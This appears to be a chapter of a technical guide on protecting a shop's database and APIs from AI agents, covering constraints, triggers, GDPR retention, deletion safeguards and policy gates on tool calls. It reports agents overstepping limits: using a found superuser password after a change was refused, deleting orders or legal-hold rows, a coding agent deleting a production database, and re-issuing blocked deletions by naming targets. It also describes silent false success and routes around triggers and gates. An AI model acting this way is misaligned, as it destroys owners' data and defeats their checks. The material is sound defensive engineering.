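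The drawback is that developers have to foresee what the agent will need. A customer who asks for something unusual has to wait for a member of staff or a new operation. This is a bigger problem for questions than for changes, since customers ask all sorts of questions but a support agent makes only a few kinds of change. The shop could let the agent write its own SQL for look-ups, within its narrow read permissions, and require fixed operations for every change. *AgentNLQ* (2026), a system for look-ups only, turns plain-language questions into SQL, blocks statements that change the database, and can limit how many rows a query returns.

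### Deleting a customer with 12 orders and 12 invoices

Even with narrow operations, the tables need rules of their own, because an operation can have a bug and other programs use the same tables. The simplest rules are constraints, which are conditions that the database checks whenever data changes. Here is a small version of the shop's database:

```sql
CREATE TABLE customers (
  customer_id integer PRIMARY KEY,
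  name        text,
  email       text,
  closed_on   date
);
CREATE TABLE orders (
  order_id    integer PRIMARY KEY,
  customer_id integer NOT NULL REFERENCES customers ON DELETE CASCADE,
  price       numeric NOT NULL CHECK (price >= 0)
);
CREATE TABLE invoices (
  invoice_id  integer PRIMARY KEY,
  customer_id integer NOT NULL REFERENCES customers ON DELETE CASCADE,
  billed_to   text    NOT NULL,
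  issued_on   date    NOT NULL,
  total       numeric NOT NULL CHECK (total >= 0)
);
```

`REFERENCES customers` creates a foreign key, so the customer number in each order must match an existing customer. Enforcing the shop's rule that every order belongs to a customer also requires `NOT NULL`, because a foreign key normally doesn't check rows where the column is empty.

The words after `ON DELETE` determine what happens to a customer's orders and invoices when someone deletes the customer. Suppose customer 4182 has 12 orders and 12 invoices, and a program with permission to delete customers runs `DELETE FROM customers WHERE customer_id = 4182`:

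| | `ON DELETE CASCADE` | `ON DELETE RESTRICT` |
|---|---|---|
| Customer record | Deleted | Kept |
| 12 orders | Deleted | Kept |
| 12 invoices | Deleted | Kept |
| Result returned | `DELETE 1` | An error |

With `CASCADE`, the statement deletes 25 rows, but PostgreSQL reports only the one from the table named in the statement. An agent relying on that count would tell its user it had deleted one record.

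With `RESTRICT`, the agent learns why the deletion failed. In an example from Supabase's *Cascade Deletes*, the error message includes the constraint, the key and the table that still refers to the row.

PostgreSQL's *Constraints* recommends `CASCADE` for rows that are part of something else, such as the lines of an order, and `RESTRICT` or the similar default, `NO ACTION`, for things that exist independently. Invoices clearly belong in the second group, since the shop must keep them after the customer has left. An administrator can change the existing foreign key on orders like this, and then do the same for invoices:

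```sql
ALTER TABLE orders
  DROP CONSTRAINT orders_customer_id_fkey,
  ADD CONSTRAINT orders_customer_id_fkey
    FOREIGN KEY (customer_id) REFERENCES customers ON DELETE RESTRICT;
```

`RESTRICT` protects the customer record as long as other rows refer to it, but not those rows themselves. An agent that reads "still referenced from table invoices" could conclude that it should delete the invoices first.

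### A retention trigger and a row limit

A `CHECK` constraint can't enforce the retention period, because PostgreSQL evaluates it only when someone inserts or updates a row. The shop needs a trigger, a function that the database runs automatically when a certain kind of change happens. This one blocks the deletion of any invoice less than seven years old:

```sql
CREATE FUNCTION keep_invoices() RETURNS trigger LANGUAGE plpgsql AS $$
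BEGIN
  IF OLD.issued_on > current_date - interval '7 years' THEN
    RAISE EXCEPTION 'Invoice % must be kept until %',
      OLD.invoice_id, (OLD.issued_on + interval '7 years')::date;
  END IF;
  RETURN OLD;
END $$;

CREATE TRIGGER keep_invoices BEFORE DELETE ON invoices
  FOR EACH ROW EXECUTE FUNCTION keep_invoices();
```

`OLD` is the row the statement is trying to delete. If a statement covers twelve invoices and one of them is too recent, the error cancels the whole statement and all twelve stay. PostgreSQL's *Overview of Trigger Behavior* confirms that cascaded deletions fire triggers too, so deleting customer 4182 would fail and leave all 25 rows in place even if someone had left `CASCADE` on the invoices table.

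The error matters because a trigger can instead return `NULL`, which silently skips the row. In *Trigger violates foreign key constraint*, the PostgreSQL developer Laurenz Albe shows that such a trigger can cancel a cascaded deletion halfway, leaving a row that refers to a deleted parent. Another developer, Tom Lane, replied that this was by design, because triggers work at a lower level than foreign keys.

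The shop can also limit how many rows one statement may change. This requires a trigger that runs once per statement and receives all the affected rows in a temporary table, here called `changed`:

```sql
CREATE FUNCTION limit_rows() RETURNS trigger LANGUAGE plpgsql AS $$
DECLARE
  n bigint;
BEGIN
  SELECT count(*) INTO n FROM changed;
  IF n > TG_ARGV[0]::bigint THEN
    RAISE EXCEPTION 'Statement affects % rows of %; the limit is %',
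      n, TG_TABLE_NAME, TG_ARGV[0];
  END IF;
  RETURN NULL;
END $$;

CREATE TRIGGER limit_deletes AFTER DELETE ON orders
  REFERENCING OLD TABLE AS changed
  FOR EACH STATEMENT EXECUTE FUNCTION limit_rows(10);
CREATE TRIGGER limit_updates AFTER UPDATE ON orders
  REFERENCING OLD TABLE AS changed
  FOR EACH STATEMENT EXECUTE FUNCTION limit_rows(10);
```

Returning `NULL` is harmless here because the trigger runs after the change. According to PostgreSQL's *CREATE TRIGGER*, a trigger that uses such a table can respond to only one kind of event, so the code creates two. The count includes cascaded deletions, so under `CASCADE` this limit alone would have stopped the deletion of customer 4182, who has 12 orders.

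A limit of ten would also block the shop's own yearly clean-up. An administrator can apply it only to the agent by adding `WHEN (session_user = 'support_agent')` before `EXECUTE`. Using `current_user` instead would miss cascaded deletions, because PostgreSQL runs them as the owner of the affected table.

The limit applies to each statement, so it is most useful against a missing or badly written `WHERE` clause, a common way to lose a whole table. A script that deletes one order at a time in a loop never reaches the limit. Stopping that script would require a running count of the agent's deletions.

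### What still gets through

**TRUNCATE** empties a table without going through it row by row. PostgreSQL's *TRUNCATE* page warns that the command doesn't fire delete triggers, so `TRUNCATE invoices` would bypass the retention trigger. `TRUNCATE customers CASCADE` is worse because it also empties every table that refers to customers, even if the foreign keys use `RESTRICT`. The command needs its own permission, which the agent shouldn't have but an administrator's script might.

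`UPDATE invoices SET billed_to = ''` erases every customer's name and address but deletes no rows, so the retention trigger doesn't run. `NOT NULL` allows it because an empty string isn't null. A script can also get around the retention rule by setting `issued_on` to 2010, which makes the invoices old enough to delete.

One more trigger deals with both commands:

```sql
CREATE FUNCTION refuse_change() RETURNS trigger LANGUAGE plpgsql AS $$
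BEGIN
  RAISE EXCEPTION '% is not allowed on %', TG_OP, TG_TABLE_NAME;
END $$;

CREATE TRIGGER invoices_are_final BEFORE UPDATE OR TRUNCATE ON invoices
  FOR EACH STATEMENT EXECUTE FUNCTION refuse_change();
```

The shop then has to correct a wrong invoice by issuing a credit note, which is normal bookkeeping anyway. Data that can change later, such as whether the customer has paid, needs a separate table.

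**Owners and superusers.** A table's owner can run `ALTER TABLE invoices DISABLE TRIGGER keep_invoices`, or drop the table, which fires none of these triggers. Only a superuser can disable the built-in triggers behind foreign keys. Devienne (2025), in *DISABLE TRIGGER doc wrong?*, doubted this because his team had apparently done it as an ordinary owner, but PostgreSQL rejected the attempt when another user tested it. An owner can still drop the foreign key itself. If a superuser disables and re-enables the built-in triggers, PostgreSQL doesn't check the rows that changed in between, as a reply to *BUG #18516* explains.

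An agent with a restricted login can still do all this if it finds a more powerful login. In tests by Kaya and colleagues, agents with restricted logins came across a superuser's password in an application table in 106 trials and used it in 24. In most of those 24, the database had just rejected a change the user had asked for.

A value can have the right type and satisfy every constraint but still be wrong. If the agent records a price of €600 for a €60 order, the price is still a non-negative number and the order still belongs to a customer, but the shop could now refund ten times what the customer paid. A maximum price would catch some errors of this kind, but no constraint can detect a plausible wrong price. The shop would have to compare the price with another record, such as the payment.

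Constraints still prevent some of the situations that lead agents to delete things. In one of Kaya and colleagues' tasks, a nightly report kept failing because five orders had negative totals. The agents had to get the report working again, and in 19 of 612 trials they did so by deleting orders. A `CHECK` constraint on the total would have kept the negative values out.

### Keeping records and erasing personal data

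Customer 4182 asked the shop to delete all her data. Article 17 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right to have their personal data erased in some cases, such as when a company no longer needs it. But if the shop is Dutch, Article 52 of the Dutch General State Taxes Act requires it to keep its business records for seven years.

The GDPR resolves most of this conflict. The right to erasure doesn't apply where a company needs the data to meet a legal obligation, but this exception covers only the data that the obligation requires. The shop can keep the invoices, including the name and address on them, but they don't justify keeping her saved carts or marketing profile.

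Neither a plain deletion nor a plain refusal would therefore be right. The shop can give its agent an operation that starts the correct procedure:

```sql
CREATE FUNCTION close_account() RETURNS text
LANGUAGE plpgsql SECURITY DEFINER
SET search_path = public, pg_temp AS $$
DECLARE
  c integer;
BEGIN
  SELECT t.customer_id INTO STRICT c FROM agent_task t
    WHERE t.login = session_user;
  UPDATE customers SET closed_on = current_date WHERE customer_id = c;
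  RETURN 'Account closed. Personal data will be erased in 14 days, '
      || 'except for invoices, which the shop must keep.';
END $$;

REVOKE EXECUTE ON FUNCTION close_account() FROM PUBLIC;
GRANT EXECUTE ON FUNCTION close_account() TO support_agent;
```

`SECURITY DEFINER` makes the function run with its owner's permissions, so the agent can call it without having permission to change the customers table itself. Like `delete_cart`, the function has no argument for naming another customer. It looks up the current customer in `agent_task`, the table that already limits the agent's cart deletions.

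The function only marks the account as closed. Developers call this a soft delete, and staff can undo it by clearing one column. After two weeks, a nightly job with its own login can delete the customer's carts and set her name and email to null. The customer record stays because the orders still refer to it. The two-week delay fits within the month that the GDPR normally gives a company to respond to an erasure request.

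Soft deletion has some drawbacks. Every program has to filter out closed accounts, and a foreign key still accepts a closed account, so a program could add an order to one. Marking a record also doesn't erase it. If the nightly job stopped running, the shop would keep data it had promised to remove, so somebody needs to check that the job works. Somebody also needs to check that invoices older than seven years get deleted, since the shop generally has no further reason to keep them.

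A legal hold suspends normal deletion for records that may matter in a lawsuit or an investigation. It has no fixed end date and can outlast the seven years. The shop could list the affected customers in a table and add this check to `keep_invoices`, before `RETURN OLD`:

```sql
IF EXISTS (SELECT 1 FROM public.legal_holds h
           WHERE h.customer_id = OLD.customer_id) THEN
  RAISE EXCEPTION 'Invoice % is under a legal hold', OLD.invoice_id;
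END IF;
```

Without the `public.` prefix, a script could create an empty temporary table called `legal_holds`, and the trigger would check that table instead of the real one. The database also has to enforce the hold. Kaya and colleagues gave their protected rows a column that said `legal_hold = true`, but nothing in the database checked it, and the agents destroyed those rows.

The nightly erasure job should check the same table. The GDPR allows a company to keep data that it needs for legal claims.

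The shop can keep records that must survive even an administrator's mistake in write-once storage, which accepts new files but blocks changes and deletions until a set date. Amazon's version, S3 Object Lock, has two modes. In governance mode, users with a special permission can still delete a locked file. In compliance mode, nobody can delete it or shorten the lock period, including the account's root user. The shop could save a PDF of each invoice there on the day of issue. If an agent or an intruder later destroyed the invoices table, the PDFs would remain.

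Because nobody can undo the lock, the shop should use it only for documents it has to keep. If it also locked customers' emails for seven years, it couldn't erase them on request. A wrong invoice would also remain, next to the credit note that corrects it.

### Safer deletion in an API

API designers can build in protections that customers don't have to remember. Kaya and colleagues mention that in February 2026 a coding agent at DataTalks.Club deleted a production database on Amazon's RDS service, along with its automated snapshots. Amazon's support staff restored the database a day later from an internal copy.

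**Deletion protection** is a setting that makes a service reject deletions until someone turns it off. RDS has this setting, and it would probably have stopped the DataTalks.Club deletion at the first attempt. But an agent whose credential allows it to change the setting could read the error, turn protection off with one more API call and try again, so a different login should hold that permission.

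The search engine Elasticsearch has a milder protection, which blocks deletions that use a wildcard, such as `staging-*`, instead of full names. In the study by Kaya and colleagues, agents ran into this block in 13 trials and then deleted or emptied the same data anyway, in 12 of the trials by giving the full names. No harm resulted, because these were test data that the agents had been asked to clean up. The block makes callers name what they delete, which helps against a pattern that matches too much, but not when the agent has chosen the wrong thing to delete.

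**Delayed deletion** makes a resource unavailable at once but destroys it later. The delay has to be longer than people need to notice the loss. The ClickHouse database keeps dropped tables for 480 seconds by default, which helps someone who sees the mistake immediately. Railway's 48 hours is much better, but a shop that closes for the weekend might not notice a Friday evening deletion until Monday. A week seems a sensible minimum for business data. The service should also not let the same credential skip the delay. ClickHouse's `SYNC` option, for example, drops a table without it.

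**Confirmation** has to be something the agent can't supply by itself, as PocketOS's founder argued after losing his database. Clark and Wilson's separation of duty suggests one design, with two steps and two identities:

1. The agent sends `POST /deletions` with the customer's number. The server deletes nothing yet. It returns a reference number and its own count of what would go, such as one customer, 12 orders and 12 invoices.
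2. A manager sends `POST /deletions/93/approve`. The server accepts this call only from a manager's login and only for a limited time.

The server should do the counting, because the agent may be wrong about what it is deleting. Amazon S3 has a related option, MFA Delete, which requires a code from a physical device or an app to permanently delete a stored version of a file.

**Limits on quantity** cap the damage from calls that are acceptable one at a time. Many APIs limit requests per minute, but this does little for refunds because a single request can pay out thousands of euros. The shop's refunds API should limit the amount per refund and the total per day for each login. With limits of €100 per refund and €500 per day, an agent that misreads every email costs the shop at most €500 before someone has to look into it.

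If a refund succeeds but the reply gets lost, the agent may send the request again. Payment APIs commonly prevent a duplicate refund by letting the caller attach a unique key to each request. If the server receives the same key again, it returns the original result without issuing another refund. The program around the model should create the key, because the model might generate a new one for each attempt.

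### Rules in the database or in application code

Most companies keep their more complicated rules in application code, the programs between users and the database. Kalumin and Deshpande (2026), in *When the Application Layer Is Disposable*, argue that this no longer works when agents write directly to the database. The agent's code skips the application's checks, and any checks in the agent's own code are lost when people discard it, often after a single task.

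To test this, they chose six rules that were missing from a database's definition, such as a limit of five students per adviser. They asked two models, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6-Terra, to write SQL for one change under each rule, five times per model. When the prompt didn't mention the rules, none of the 60 answers contained any check.

That result is less bad than it sounds, because neither the prompt nor the database contained the rules. A human programmer might also have written a plain `INSERT` and expected the database to report any problem. The researchers read the SQL but did not run it.

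The 60 answers to prompts that did state the rules are stronger evidence. Four still had no check, and one was empty. Forty had a condition that made the statement do nothing, and raise no error, if it would break a rule. An agent that didn't look at the number of changed rows would report success. The other 15 checked the rule and raised an error, but many of these checks could fail when two programs wrote at the same time. Only one of the 60 used PostgreSQL's general solution, which is to run the transaction in its strictest isolation mode and retry it after a conflict.

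The shop's refund rule has the same timing problem. Suppose two requests for €40 arrive together for a €60 order. Each check finds no earlier refund and approves, so the shop pays €80. If the shop runs the refunds API itself, the API can prevent this by locking the order first:

```sql
BEGIN;
SELECT price FROM orders WHERE order_id = 70311 FOR UPDATE;
SELECT coalesce(sum(amount), 0) FROM refunds WHERE order_id = 70311;
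-- The API stops here if this sum plus the new refund exceeds the price.
INSERT INTO refunds (order_id, amount) VALUES (70311, 40);
COMMIT;
```

The second request waits at `FOR UPDATE` until the first finishes, so its sum includes the first €40. This works only if every program that issues refunds takes the same lock. Even one script that inserts a refund without taking the lock can break the rule, which is a practical reason why Clark and Wilson insist on a single vetted procedure.

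Developers find application code easier to test and change than triggers, and it can use facts that the database doesn't have, such as a payment company's records or who asked for the refund. Triggers also slow down database writes, and each one needs the same care with simultaneous changes. Kalumin and Deshpande concede that a standard layer in front of the database would work as well if every write had to go through it.

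The choice between the database and the API depends mainly on whether anything can bypass the application. If the agent can reach the data only through an API, a check there protects the data from the agent. If the agent or any other program can log in to the database directly and write to it, the important rules need to be in the database. For the shop, the retention rule and the link between orders and customers make sense in the database, because they should hold whoever makes the change. The refund rule fits better in the API, which should then be the only program with permission to add refunds.

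Databases may take over more of this work. Kalumin and Deshpande know of only one major system, Oracle 26ai, that supports the SQL standard's general rules across several tables, but with significant limits. Their prototype for PostgreSQL keeps compact indexes of the facts these rules depend on. In their tests, it was up to 2.41 times as fast as the better of the existing correct methods. For now, it works only if everything that writes to the database calls its functions, so an agent that sends ordinary SQL would bypass it.

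They also propose that a database should be able to try out a new rule by reporting violations before it blocks them. The shop can already do this with its triggers. If `keep_invoices` uses `RAISE WARNING` instead of `RAISE EXCEPTION` for the first week, PostgreSQL allows the deletions and, with its default settings, records each one in the server log. The shop can then find out which of its own programs delete recent invoices. It should take a backup first, because the trigger won't protect the invoices during that week.

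## Checking each call against fixed rules before it runs

The shop can put the refund rule in the refunds API only if it runs that API. Suppose a payment company runs it instead and accepts any refund request with a valid key. The shop can't change another company's server, but it can add a check to its own program, the one that holds the key and forwards the agent's requests. This kind of check is called a gate. *Reason Less, Verify More* defines it as a function:

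g(tool name, arguments, database state) → {allow, reject}

A gate calls no model and changes no data, so the same call and the same data always give the same answer. If the gate rejects a call, the program doesn't send it and gives the agent the reason instead of a result. When several gates apply, the program runs them in order and stops at the first rejection. A permissive tool behind a good gate works like a tool that enforces the rules itself, at least for calls that go through the gate.

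### A gate for the refund rule

This gate enforces the shop's rule that refunds never exceed the order's value. `db.value` stands for a helper that runs a query and returns one value.

```python
from decimal import Decimal

def refund_gate(tool_name, args, db):
    if tool_name != "issue_refund":
        return "allow", ""
    amount = Decimal(str(args["amount"]))
    price = db.value(
        "SELECT price FROM orders WHERE order_id = %s",
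        args["order_id"])
    if price is None:
        return "reject", "This order does not exist."
    refunded = db.value(
        "SELECT coalesce(sum(amount), 0) FROM refunds "
        "WHERE order_id = %s AND status <> 'failed'",
        args["order_id"])
    left = price - refunded
    if not 0 < amount <= left:
        return "reject", f"The most you can refund on this order is €{left}."
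    return "allow", ""
```

Suppose order 70311 cost €60 and the shop has already refunded €40. If the agent requests another €40, the gate rejects the call and returns €20 as the most that can still be refunded. The agent can then refund €20 or explain the limit to the customer.

The agent supplies only the order number and the amount, and the gate looks up the rest. If the agent also supplied the order's price and the gate relied on it, an agent that had misread the price could get an excessive refund approved. The gate rejects negative amounts because a refund of −€40 would lower the total of earlier refunds and make room for a larger one later.

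The gate's check is only as accurate as the `refunds` table. If staff sometimes issue refunds on the payment company's website, the gate has to get the earlier refunds from the payment company instead.

### When the gate itself fails

A gate can crash, lose its database connection or take too long, so someone has to decide in advance what happens to the call. In *Reason Less, Verify More*, the call goes ahead if a gate crashes, which keeps bugs in the gates from blocking legitimate work. That is reasonable in an experiment, but at the shop a database fault would switch off the refund rule. The checker in *AgentTrust* (Yang, 2026) instead responds to any internal error with "review", which holds the call for a person or a second policy, and 13 automated tests cover this behaviour.

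The shop should reject refunds and deletions when a gate fails. Customers will then wait for refunds during an outage, which seems a minor inconvenience. The error message should explain that the check itself failed, or the agent may tell a customer that she isn't entitled to a refund.

Missing data can also disable a rule without causing an error. *NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) distinguishes prohibitions, which block a call while a condition holds, from preconditions, which block it until a condition holds. If the relevant fact is missing, a prohibition lets the call through and a precondition blocks it. For example, "reject if the order is marked as fully refunded" would allow another refund on a fully refunded order that was never marked. The shop's gate is a precondition because it allows a refund only if it finds the order and enough of the price is left to refund.

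An operator can test this by cutting off the gate's database access in a test environment and having the agent request a €1 refund, which should fail.

### When the data changes after the check

A gate's result can be out of date by the time the call runs. Two simultaneous refund requests could both pass. The lock that prevents this in the shop's own API isn't enough here, because another company's server processes the payment. If the shop held the lock until the payment company replied, other programs would have to wait. A crash at the wrong moment could also erase the shop's record of a refund the payment company had already paid.

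The program around the gate can avoid both problems by reserving the money first:

1. Start a transaction and lock the order with `SELECT ... FOR UPDATE`.
2. Run the gate in the same transaction.
3. If the gate allows the refund, add it to the `refunds` table with the status `pending` and commit.
4. Send the request to the payment company with a unique key.
5. Change the status to `paid` or `failed`.

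The gate counts pending refunds, so the money is already reserved when a second request arrives. If the payment company's reply gets lost, the refund stays pending until the program has repeated the request with the same key. As with the lock, every program that issues refunds has to follow the same steps.

### Gates on 50 airline tasks

Reddy, Challaram and Basu tested gates on the airline tasks in τ²-bench, a customer-service benchmark in which a second model plays the customer. The benchmark scores each run by the database's final state. Its airline tools carry out changes even when the airline's written policy forbids them.

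The agent was gpt-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, which attempted each of the 50 tasks five times. Without gates it succeeded in 74 of 250 runs, or 29.6%. In 78% of the failures, the database ended up wrong although no tool had reported an error. The researchers then added four gates, which rejected:

- cancellations that the policy forbids because of the fare, the timing, the insurance or a flight already taken
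- baggage changes that misprice free bags or remove bags against the policy
- changes to the number of passengers
- changes to a record that the agent hasn't read in the same session

Success rose to 105 of 250 runs (42.0%). With only five runs per task, this could have been luck, so the researchers repeated the test with 15 new random seeds per task. In the repeat, success rose from 30.8% to 43.1%, almost exactly the same improvement.

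The gates rejected at least one call on 26 of the 50 tasks, and most of the improvement came from those tasks:

| Tasks | Without gates | With gates | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26 where a gate rejected a call | 18 of 130 (13.8%) | 43 of 130 (33.1%) | +19.2 points |
| 24 where no gate did | 56 of 120 (46.7%) | 62 of 120 (51.7%) | +5.0 points |
| All 50 | 74 of 250 (29.6%) | 105 of 250 (42.0%) | +12.4 points |

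The overall change is the average of the two groups, weighted by their size:

26/50 × 19.2 + 24/50 × 5.0 = 9.98 + 2.40 ≈ 12.4

A gate that rejects nothing can't change the outcome, so the 5.0 points are probably chance, and their confidence interval includes zero. The gates likely account for the other 10 points or so.

The gates also made the agent more consistent, raising the share of tasks it completed in all five runs from 8.0% to 26.0%. They helped most on a task where the customer lies to get a forbidden cancellation. Across several models and settings, agents with gates handled this task correctly 16 times out of 16, compared with at most once in 16 for agents without them. The cancellation gate reads the booking from the database, so the customer's lies don't affect its result.

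Even with gates, 145 of the 250 runs failed. Many silent failures don't involve these four rules, and an agent can still fail after a gate has stopped a forbidden change. The researchers didn't test whether stating the four rules more forcefully in the prompt would have worked as well as the gates. Stronger wording probably wouldn't have helped with the lying customer, because the agent has the wrong facts in that case.

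### How often the gates were right

The researchers compared each rejected call with the benchmark's correct solution. A block was wrong if the correct solution included the change. They audited five gates, one of which they had left out of the final four:

| Gate | Calls blocked | Correct blocks | Success if removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancellations | 161 | 161 | −2 points |
| Reading before changing | 90 | 70 | +3 points |
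| Baggage | 42 | 2 | +3 points |
| Basic economy fares (not in the final four) | 18 | 15 | +6 points |
| Number of passengers | 9 | 9 | +4 points |

The baggage gate was wrong 40 times out of 42. Fixed code can repeat the same mistake every time it runs, so the shop should log its gates' rejections and have someone check a sample. In the last column, removing the passenger gate raised success by 4 points even though all nine of its blocks were correct, so differences of this size may be chance.

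The retail tasks in τ²-bench served as a control, because many of the retail tools already enforce the rules. On eight of these tasks, 40 of 64 runs succeeded without gates and 37 of 64 succeeded with them. The difference could be due to chance, but the researchers attribute most of it to a bug in a gate that blocked corrected calls the tool would have accepted. A redundant gate can therefore do harm, and a developer who controls the tool should put the rule in the tool instead.

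The measured gain also depends on the choice of tasks. On eight airline tasks picked because they provoke forbidden changes, the same gates raised success by 30 points instead of 12.4. Readers of a supplier's test results should ask how the supplier chose the tasks.

### Results with newer models

The researchers also ran the airline tasks with a stronger model, GPT-5.2, and its success rate rose from 61.2% without gates to 71.6% with them. This result is weaker because they didn't repeat the experiment, and the confidence interval for the gain runs from 0.4 to 20.8 points. The gates rejected calls in 43 of the 250 runs, so GPT-5.2 was still attempting changes that the policy forbids. On three tasks where gates rejected calls, it did worse with gates than without them.

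Yu and colleagues used the same benchmark in October 2026 with gemma-4-26B, a model small enough for a company to run on its own computers. They counted forbidden changes directly, using a separate set of hand-written rules. With their gate, the share of the agent's changes that broke a rule fell from 66.3% to 2.6% on the airline tasks and from 30.8% to 6.9% on the retail tasks. The success rate on airline tasks rose from 39.2% to 47.6%, though a difference that large in single runs could be due to chance. The success rate on retail tasks stayed about the same.

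The retail tools enforce some of the policy's rules themselves, but not all of them. Most of the retail calls that the gate blocked lacked the customer's confirmation, which the policy requires before each change. How to count confirmations is debatable. If one "yes" covers several announced changes, the retail rate without a gate falls from 30.8% to 13.6%.

Results with Llama-3.3-70B, an older model, suggest that these airline tasks are well suited to gates. With the gate, this agent made only 28 changes in 250 runs and succeeded in 117 of them, so it changed nothing in at least 89 of the successful runs. Many of the tasks are evidently requests that the agent should turn down. The shop's customers mostly ask for things they are entitled to, so a gate there would probably prevent some bad refunds without raising the overall success rate much.

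Neither study tested the leading models of late 2026, so it is unclear how often those models would attempt a forbidden change. The shop can justify the refund gate without knowing this, because the gate takes an afternoon to write and costs almost nothing to run.

### General policy systems

The shop can write its few gates in Python, but a company with hundreds of tools may want a policy system that keeps all its rules in one place and one language.

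*AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) lets users write rules that name an event, the conditions to check and the response. One rule asks the user for approval when a money transfer isn't going to a family member. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) uses lists of allowed and forbidden calls and blocks any call that neither list covers. *Solver-Aided Verification of Policy Compliance in Tool-Augmented LLM Agents* (Winston, Winston and Just, 2026) translates a policy into logical formulas. A solver (a program that works out whether a set of formulas can all be true together) then checks each call. AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* describes a commercial service whose gateway sits between agents and their tools and checks each call against policies in Cedar, Amazon's language for access rules.

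| System | What a rule can use | Who writes the rules | What the source measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentSpec | An event and any condition a developer can program | Developers, or a model with human review | It stopped over 90% of unsafe code runs. A robot agent's hazardous actions fell to zero, and its success on safe tasks fell from 58.62% to 54.26% |
| Progent | The tool's name and arguments | A model for each task, plus fixed rules from the organisation | Successful attacks fell from 39.9% to 1.0% on one benchmark and from 70.3% to 3.9% on another |
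| Solver | Arguments and facts from the conversation, combined with logic and arithmetic | An expert with a model's help | On the τ²-bench airline tasks, forbidden changes fell from about half of all changes to 29%, but correct changes also fell slightly |
| Cedar in AgentCore | The tool's arguments and the caller's identity | Administrators, directly or through a model that translates plain language | AWS gives no test results |

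These numbers can't be used to rank the systems because they measure different things. The AgentSpec and Progent tests cover risky code, physical hazards and attacks through planted instructions, so they provide little evidence about business rules. Results also vary with the set-up. Yu and colleagues reran Progent on the banking part of its first benchmark with gemma-4-26B. Progent cut the success rate of attacks from 46.5% to 5.6%, but it also cut the success rate on ordinary tasks from 79.2% to 62.5%. Their own gate stopped every attack in the same test, with a 70.8% success rate on ordinary tasks, although they wrote the banking policy themselves.

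### Where the facts come from

The shop mainly needs a system that can enforce its refund rule, which depends on the order's price and earlier refunds. AgentSpec can, because its conditions are Python functions and a developer could put the refund gate's queries in one. Progent's rules only compare a call's arguments with fixed values. They can enforce "no refund above €100", but they can't work out that order 70311 has only €20 left to refund. Progent's model can update the rules after a look-up, but then the model has to calculate the remaining amount.

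Cedar in AgentCore has a similar limit. According to AWS's *Schema constraints*, a policy can use only the tool's input and the caller's identity. One of AWS's examples forbids refunds more than 90 days after the order date, which it takes from the tool's input. The model supplies that input, so the policy may check a wrong date. The caller's identity is more reliable because it comes from the login. For rules that need stored data, an operator can add an interceptor, which could look up the order. HKU SPACE's *Secure AI agents with Policy and Lambda interceptors in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* (2026) describes interceptors as custom code that runs before or after a tool call.

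The solver can handle the arithmetic, but a model extracts the facts from the conversation, where a customer's false claim may appear next to the true record. Yu and colleagues' gate uses only tool results and the user's messages, not the agent's statements, so an attacker gains nothing by persuading the agent to report that the customer approved a transfer.

### Mistakes in the rules

Even simple rules can be mistranslated into code or logic. AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies* describes a refund limit of "$500 or less", but its example tests for `amount < 500` and so rejects a refund of exactly $500. An early version of Winston and colleagues' formulas had a worse error. It permitted cancellations within 24 hours of booking but never prohibited later ones, so the solver let those through. People usually understand "you may cancel within 24 hours" to rule out later cancellations, but a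 solver blocks them only if the formulas explicitly prohibit them. The researchers ended up reviewing and correcting the formulas by hand.

Models make many such mistakes when they turn a written policy into rules. Yu and colleagues had gemma-4-26B do this and found that 37% of the airline rules and 13% of the retail rules could not work as written. One rule blocked every tool until the agent had authenticated the customer, including the tools that perform the authentication. In AgentSpec's tests, OpenAI's o1 wrote rules for the robot agent that were right in 95.56% of the cases they flagged but caught only 70.96% of the hazards.

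Software can find some of these errors. Cedar's analysis tool detects policies that can never allow anything, such as one that requires a customer to be in both the Gold and Platinum tiers. It also reports whether an edit makes a policy stricter or looser, which isn't always obvious. In AWS's example, adding a condition to an exception allows more orders.

Progent uses a solver to compare each new set of rules with the old one. It applies changes that only remove permissions and requires approval for any that add them. The approver can be a person or a fixed setting. In the main tests the approver accepted everything, so the low attack rates don't depend on careful approval.

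Replaying old calls catches rules that work as written but have the wrong effect. In a telecom test, one instruction was to check that a bill was overdue before requesting payment. Yu and colleagues' system turned this into a rule that banned payment requests for overdue bills. When they ran the rule over recorded calls from successful runs, it rejected 47 of 49 payment requests. The shop can test its refund gate the same way by running it over last month's refunds in date order and investigating every rejection.

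### A tool's own "destructive" label

Tools on MCP servers can carry labels such as `readOnlyHint` and `destructiveHint`, which an operator with many tools might use to decide which calls need a gate. The Model Context Protocol (2026) blog stresses that these labels are only hints. Nothing guarantees that they match what the tool does, and an agent program must not trust them unless it trusts the server. By default, a tool without labels counts as one that can destroy data.

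Even an honest developer could reasonably label a refund tool as non-destructive, because the protocol contrasts "destructive" changes with additive ones and a refund only adds a record. The shop would still lose the money, so it should keep its own list of tools, assign a gate to each one that changes data or pays out money, and reject calls to any tool that isn't on the list. That way, if a supplier adds a tool, the agent can't use it until someone has reviewed it.

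### What a gate can't catch

**Some rules need judgement.** The shop may want to refund customers whose goods arrived damaged. A gate can check the amount, but it can't use the database to determine whether a photo shows real damage. Such cases need a person or a model-based check, and the model can be wrong. *PolicyGuide* (2026), which has a model check an agent's workflow against a policy, calls its method "a probabilistic aid for policy adherence, not a guarantee".

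Calls that are each permitted can do harm in sequence. An agent that may edit orders could raise an order's price and then refund more than the customer paid, unless the gate checks the refund against the original payment instead of the price. Yang describes an agent that reads a file of secrets, encodes it and uploads it, and each step looks harmless. His checker looks for seven known kinds of sequence. *Policy Compiler for Secure Agentic Systems* (2026) covers more by checking each call against earlier events as well as the current state. Both approaches require someone to write a rule for the sequence in advance, and some problems appear only when a system checks the whole task before its changes take effect.

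The shop's agent writes scripts, so routes around the refund gate are a serious problem. A script that can send requests to the payment company with the shop's key bypasses the gate. AgentCore's policies likewise cover only the calls that go through its gateway. The payment key should therefore exist only in the program that runs the gate, and the sandbox's allowlist should include that program's host but not the payment company's.

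A script that issues three refunds may also complete two before the gate rejects the third. *LACUNA* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reduces this problem by having a compiler check the whole script before any of it runs. If the script calls a missing tool or uses the wrong type of data, the compiler rejects it. But the compiler can't look up how much of an order can still be refunded, so the agent has to expect some refunds in a batch to fail.

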